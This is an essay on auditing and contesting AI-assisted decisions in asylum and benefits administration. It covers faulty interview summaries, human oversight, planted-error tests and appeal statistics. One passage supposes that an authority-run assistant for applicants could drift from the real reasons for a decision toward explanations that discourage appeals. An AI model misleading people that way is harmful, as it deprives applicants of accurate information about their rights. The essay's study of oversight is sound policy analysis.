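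An inspection could help even before the inspector reports. ICIBI's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration Annual Report* says that advance notice of an inspection has often prompted the Home Office to make improvements. The inspector also asks outside groups what to examine, so lawyers who have found several faulty summaries can submit them together. But David Bolt, then the chief inspector, warned that the 2025–26 budget no longer covered the usual 30 staff and that there would be fewer inspections.

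### People who have already been refused

Withdrawing a tool protects future applicants but does not reopen old decisions. When the Home Office dropped visa streaming, it promised a new way of allocating future applications. Someone refused in 2017 still had a refusal on record, which could count against them in later applications, and they probably would not have known how the tool had rated them.

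Refunds were relatively simple under Robodebt because the government knew whom it had billed and how much they had paid. Dutch parents had to apply for compensation themselves. Nearly 70,000 did so by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the authorities accepted more than half of those claims. Recognised victims received at least €30,000, but some of their children had spent years in care, a harm that money could not undo.

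To put past cases right, an asylum authority would need to have kept the tool's outputs, so that it could identify the decisions they might have affected. It would also need current contact details, including for people it had removed from the country. It would then have to offer a fresh decision, even after the normal deadline had passed, by someone who had not seen the faulty output. People may be afraid to accept unless the authority promises not to use the review to take away any status they already have.

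The time this would take is a fair objection, but the authority can start with refusals, where a mistake could put someone in danger. In the Home Office's pilot, each transcript took 72 minutes to read without a summary. At that rate, rereading 1,000 transcripts would take 1,200 hours, or about three and a half weeks for ten people working seven hours a day. Reconsidering the claims where they found a serious omission would take more time.

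The Home Office could begin with the 45 summaries that failed its own checks between April and July 2026. It should be able to trace them to individual applicants. Since it doesn't tell applicants about the summaries, those people probably don't know that theirs failed.

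## Building and checking a process that can overturn recommendations

The Home Office knows about its 45 failed summaries only because specialists checked a sample. An authority that plans for challenge from the start can find such faults sooner and correct them more cheaply. Its auditor needs to find out whether an applicant with a good objection would get a wrong recommendation overturned. The auditor has to examine how the authority has arranged the work and then test that arrangement, because a written promise of human review doesn't show that it would happen.

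### Whether to use a tool at all

Landau and colleagues wrote their 2024 recommendations after a workshop with American officials, technology companies and advocates. They want designers to always consider not deploying a tool, and to build in an "off-ramp", a way to stop using a tool that proves too hard to contest. They admit that deciding to stop is very hard once an agency has spent heavily.

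Keeping the option to stop using a tool also has an ongoing cost, because the authority must keep staff who can do the work without it. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends checking this by periodically testing staff without the tool.

The contract with the supplier can also affect whether people can challenge a decision. Landau and colleagues say that contractors should not be able to use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge, and that a system must produce the same result from the same inputs. A language model may word a summary differently each time, so an asylum office should store the original summary with the model version and the prompt. Landau and colleagues also recommend testing the challenge process on real examples before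 launch, without leaving anyone in the test worse off than under the old system.

These recommendations rest on expert judgement rather than a comparison of agencies that did and didn't follow them. They called for binding federal standards that would build on an executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### What the caseworker sees, and when

A caseworker can check a tool's report that "the passport number differs from the visa record", but not a risk score of 0.5. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, warns that a red score can imply fraud where there is none. More detail can also mislead, and it helps only if the caseworker can compare it with the file. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations made people trust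 recommendations more, even incorrect ones.

When a tool selects people for checks, the Dutch regulator suggests adding some people chosen at random from those it did not select. The caseworker then can't assume that everyone on the list is suspicious, and the authority learns what the tool misses. Because this means checking people whom officials would otherwise have left alone, it is better suited to file checks than to home visits.

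People tend to cling to whatever they see first, so an authority can make caseworkers record a preliminary view before they see the tool's output, a technique called cognitive forcing. Green, who is sceptical of most human oversight, cites experiments in which it improved the decisions people made with an algorithm's help. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the other choices here, though it doesn't come from asylum offices.

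Cognitive forcing requires a caseworker to form her own view before seeing the tool's output. For interview summaries, this would use up the time the tool is supposed to save, because she would have to read the whole transcript first. The summary could still alert her to an arrest she had overlooked. An authority that wants to keep most of the time saving could require this step in a random tenth of cases and compare those decisions with the rest.

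Linking each sentence of a summary to the transcript takes little effort and makes checking quicker, but people may not use the links. In *AI-Voyager* (2026), 24 people used an AI system to read bills they didn't know. The citations reassured them that the answers had a source, but they rarely opened it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking an AI agent's work. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

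Links also can't lead anyone to a fact that the summary left out. Software could instead highlight the parts of the transcript that the summary doesn't cite, which would have included page 38 of Tesfay's interview. Many of the highlighted passages would be trivial, so the authority would have to test whether caseworkers kept reading them.

### Bringing in the applicant and a second official

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) describes a practice from Australian administrative law that would suit advisory tools. If a decision is likely to go against someone, the official tells them and lets them respond before deciding. An asylum office could send the applicant the summary, photo match or dialect report and allow, say, ten days for comments. The applicant is the person most likely to spot a mistake, and letting them comment would require only a short delay and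 some translation.

Many people will need more than disclosure to contest a decision. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) interviewed people seeking land or housing near Chennai and Boston, along with the lawyers, charity workers and officials they dealt with. They found that clear information was necessary but not sufficient, and that much depended on helpers who stayed with a case. These services did not use algorithms, but an asylum seeker who receives a summary in English faces the same difficulty. The authority should therefore pay for interpretation and advice, and should not treat silence as agreement.

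If caseworkers also have to give reasons for accepting recommendations, which takes minutes per case, some will paste in stock phrases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of accepted recommendations for rubber-stamping, which would at least expose the practice.

A second official gives more protection if she has not seen the tool's output. Suppose two officials each catch 35% of errors and their misses are unrelated. Both miss an error 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65), so together they catch 58%. The gain shrinks if both start from the same misleading summary, so the second official should see neither the summary nor her colleague's conclusion.

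This nearly doubles the amount of reading, so an authority might use it only for refusals and a sample of other cases. For decisions with legal effects, the EDPS recommends independent review by more than one person and a procedure for settling disagreements.

### Logs and reopened cases

A useful log records the tool's output and version, the order in which the caseworker opened the documents, and her reasons. The EDPS suggests analysing a fixed share of logs, such as 10%, covering decisions both for and against people. The Dutch regulator warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm openly, so managers should use the logs to find faults in the process before using them to judge individual staff.

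Some evidence suggests that access to records helps people win challenges. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists legal and political challenges over government benefits by how much evidence became available. Challengers had full access and succeeded in Robodebt and the Idaho care budget case, among others. This doesn't prove that access caused the success. People in California got mass benefit lockouts reversed without any access, and the paper lists SyRI as a full-access case although the Dutch state withheld its risk model.

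With logs, an office can also reopen similar cases. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual outcome, so a successful appeal should trigger a search for other decisions made with the same version of the tool. An office with a backlog has a motive to define "similar" narrowly, so an auditor should ask to see cases it has reopened.

Someone also needs the power to stop the tool in the meantime. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of recruitment software that transcribes some applicants' speech less accurately. The person assessing an applicant can ignore the software's evaluation, and a separate team that monitors the overall results can switch the evaluation off. An asylum office could give staff the same powers over summaries of interviews conducted in a particular language.

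### A test with planted errors

The most direct way to learn whether officers catch wrong outputs is to give them some. The Dutch regulator calls this mystery shopping. An asylum office could adapt the procedure in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) for testing judgement about AI output. Experts would first agree on an accurate summary of a closed case and keep a copy. They would then introduce one known error into the summary, such as deleting a threat. Some officers would review the file as usual, and others would be told to look for mistakes.

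Suppose officers working as usual review 60 such files and catch 21 of the errors, or 35%. Another 60 files would give a somewhat different result, so the auditor needs an interval. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where *p* is the share caught (0.35), *n* is the number of errors (60) and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 24% to 48%.

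The authority can't keep claiming that its officers catch most errors of this kind. If it set a standard of 80% before the test, the officers clearly fell short. But the interval assumes that the 60 results are independent. If 12 officers reviewed five files each, an officer who missed one error may be more likely to miss the next. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between one officer's results, the 60 results carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. The interval then widens to about 21% to 52%, and the auditor can no longer rule out that officers catch half of the errors.

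The 65% is the share of serious omissions that officers missed in the test, not the share of decisions that are wrong. Most summaries may contain no such error, and some errors would not change the decision. If 100 of 1,000 summaries had a serious omission and officers missed 65% of them, 65 would go unnoticed, but the test doesn't measure how many summaries have serious omissions. It also can't show that the tool made officers worse, because that would need a comparison group working without it.

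The rate for real errors may not be 35% either. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on answers drawn from databases. Checks that used an AI judge stopped 70–90% of planted errors, but the system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model itself produced. Planted errors may also be easier for people to spot.

Missing information may be harder to spot than added false statements. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions. A test that contains only false statements could therefore make an office's checks look more reliable than they are.

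An asylum office should measure false alarms, which Litvak did not do. Unless it knows how often officers also object to accurate summaries, it can't tell whether the 35% reflects skill or general suspicion.

The officers told to look for mistakes help explain the result. If they catch 48 of the 60 errors, officers can find them but normally don't, so the authority should look at workload and reading order first. If they also catch about 21, officers probably need better information, such as page references or the applicant's comments.

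Testing whether officers notice anomalies should not put any applicant at risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends planting anomalies only where this won't affect individuals, which in asylum means using closed files. Managers also should not punish officers for missing a planted anomaly, or officers will learn to object to everything.

### Figures that are easy to misread

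| Measure | Tempting conclusion | Why it may be wrong | What to check alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A high rate means careful officers | They may be rejecting good recommendations | How often the tool is wrong |
| Planted errors caught | The same share of real errors gets caught | Real errors may be subtler | False alarms and audits of real files |
| Reversals on appeal | Few reversals mean good decisions | Many people with good cases never appeal, or lose without help | A random sample of refusals, including unappealed ones |
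| Number of complaints | Few complaints mean few problems | People may not know how to complain, or may be afraid to | Awareness of the procedure and access to advice |

Official advice on overrides can seem contradictory. Green points to guidance that treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign of automated decision-making, while the EDPS says that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be in use. Both warnings are reasonable, but neither supports setting a target override rate. An officer who has to reject 10% of recommendations can do so by rejecting the wrong ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading actual cases as well as checking the correction rate.

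Appeal figures mislead in a different way. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 people and 400 appeal. Of the 200 who have lawyers, 110 win, compared with 50 of the 200 who don't. The lawyers may have improved their clients' chances, or they may have picked stronger cases. The figures also don't cover the 600 people who did not appeal. Experts could separate these explanations, at least roughly, by rereading a random sample of cases from all three groups.

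An authority should also break its results down by language, nationality and representation, but small tests rarely settle such comparisons. Suppose the 60 planted errors were split equally between Arabic and Tigrinya interviews, and officers caught 14 of 30 in the first group and 7 of 30 in the second. The gap is 23 percentage points, with a margin of error of about the same size. Doubling the test to about 120 errors would give the authority a roughly 80% chance of detecting a real gap that large. Until then, it should treat the gap as a warning and read more Tigrinya files.

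### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that these policies can do harm. They let governments use flawed algorithms as long as a person can correct them. But most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people are bad at judging when to depart from an algorithm. American judges, for example, often override recommendations to release defendants. Human oversight then protects few people, but it reassures policymakers that they can safely use a tool they would not trust on its own.

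The same arrangement lets leaders shift blame. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it only a second opinion when critics pointed out its limits. Green finds a similar contradiction in the Loomis ruling on sentencing scores. If the scores cannot change any sentence, judges have no reason to use them, and if they can, the judge's discretion doesn't resolve the court's concerns about their quality.

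Green would require agencies to justify a tool in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to obtain public approval. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025) raises a similar concern about overseers and criticizes the EU's AI Act for presuming that people have "almost superhuman capacities" to monitor and correct AI systems.

An authority that has never tested its officers will find Green's argument hard to answer, but the argument is weaker against one that has tested them, published the results and changed its process. Green concedes that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors, and treats the possible benefits of better-designed oversight as an open question. A planted-error test can produce the evidence Green wants agencies to supply.

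Public approval is a less convincing safeguard in asylum. Applicants can't vote, and a public that wants fewer refugees might approve a tool that wrongly refuses them. An independent body would also need the power to reject a tool on rights grounds. The EDPS asks that failures lead to a review of the whole system instead of a search for scapegoats. An auditor can check this by asking who approved the tool and whether anyone has questioned that person about its mistakes.

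### Suspending or banning tools in asylum

The case for ending the use of automated tools is stronger in asylum than in most other fields, because an asylum office seldom learns which refusals were wrong and may be unable to bring back someone it has returned. People who want a ban can add that the authority usually designs the tests, chooses the samples and decides what to publish, so better testing won't persuade anyone who distrusts the authority.

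Supporters of the tools can reply that delay also harms people, and that a ban would apply equally to a search engine for country reports and a risk score. A ban could also rule out software that helps applicants, such as a program that compares a draft refusal with the transcript and lists the evidence missing from the refusal.

Suspension addresses most of the concerns behind a ban and is easier to defend. If officers miss most of the omissions in a test, the office should stop giving them summaries until a revised process passes, because the people at risk can't wait for gradual improvement. The authority should have to prove that the process works, and an outside body should choose the test files. A fixed end date for every trial would also help, since otherwise the authority can use continued testing as an excuse indefinitely.

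### Inconsistent officials

If an agency stops using a tool, its officials must decide without it, and they are inconsistent too. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Unless the two judges received very different cases, at least one of them decided many of them wrongly.

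Caputo argues that a shared system is easier to correct because a correction to an algorithm applies to every later case. Overturning one official's decision on appeal does little to change how thousands of colleagues decide, or even how that official decides next time.

This is an advantage, but it depends on someone finding the error, and until then the error affects every case. A program can also be consistent without being accurate, as it would be if it refused everyone. A tool trained on the Miami decisions might fall somewhere between the two judges without being any more accurate.

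A fair comparison would give the same closed files to officers working alone, officers who see the tool's output first and officers who see it after recording a view. An expert panel would judge how often each group was right and how much its members disagreed. Meanwhile, authorities could use software to address inconsistency with less risk. Caputo suggests that AI could find similar cases that had different results. An office could then send those files to a second official without telling her what the first decided.

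### AI on the applicant's side

Caputo also proposes using AI to help people understand and appeal decisions. Instead of a standard refusal letter, a claimant would receive an individual explanation of what evidence was missing. The same system would explain the deadlines, the steps in an appeal and what further evidence might help. It would give procedural information but not advice on whether to appeal, although Caputo admits that the two are hard to separate.

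Parts of this already exist. The National Justice Project, an Australian legal organisation, runs a service called Hear Me Out. According to *The Moving Frontier* (2026), people describe what happened in plain language, and the service uses AI to suggest where to complain and help draft the complaint. It also pools the information it collects, which could reveal a fault that no single complaint shows. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that checks whether the reasons given for a benefits decision are legally adequate. For Tesfay, a similar system might compare his refusal letter with the transcript and show that the letter omits the detention.

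The assistant may invent a rule or get a deadline wrong, and an applicant without a lawyer may not notice. If the authority runs the assistant, its explanations could drift from the real reasons for a decision towards whatever discourages appeals. Caputo wants safeguards against this, and notes that human officials can also write misleading explanations. Asylum seekers have a further reason to want an independent provider, because they may have to describe torture, relatives in hiding or a false passport. The provider should keep those conversations from the interior ministry and remove identifying details before pooling any of them.

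Better help would probably also bring more appeals, including weak ones. Landau and colleagues warn that bots could flood agencies with comments on proposed rules, and tribunals could face a similar problem. But a rise in appeals would be a poor reason to withdraw the help if many of them succeeded. Landau and colleagues treat a high rate of challenges as a possible sign that a system should be redesigned or shut down.

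There is little evidence yet on whether such assistants help people win. An independent organisation could also use planted errors to test this, by giving volunteers refusal letters with known mistakes. Some would work alone, some with the assistant, and some with the assistant and a human adviser. Karusala and colleagues' findings suggest that the last group would do best.
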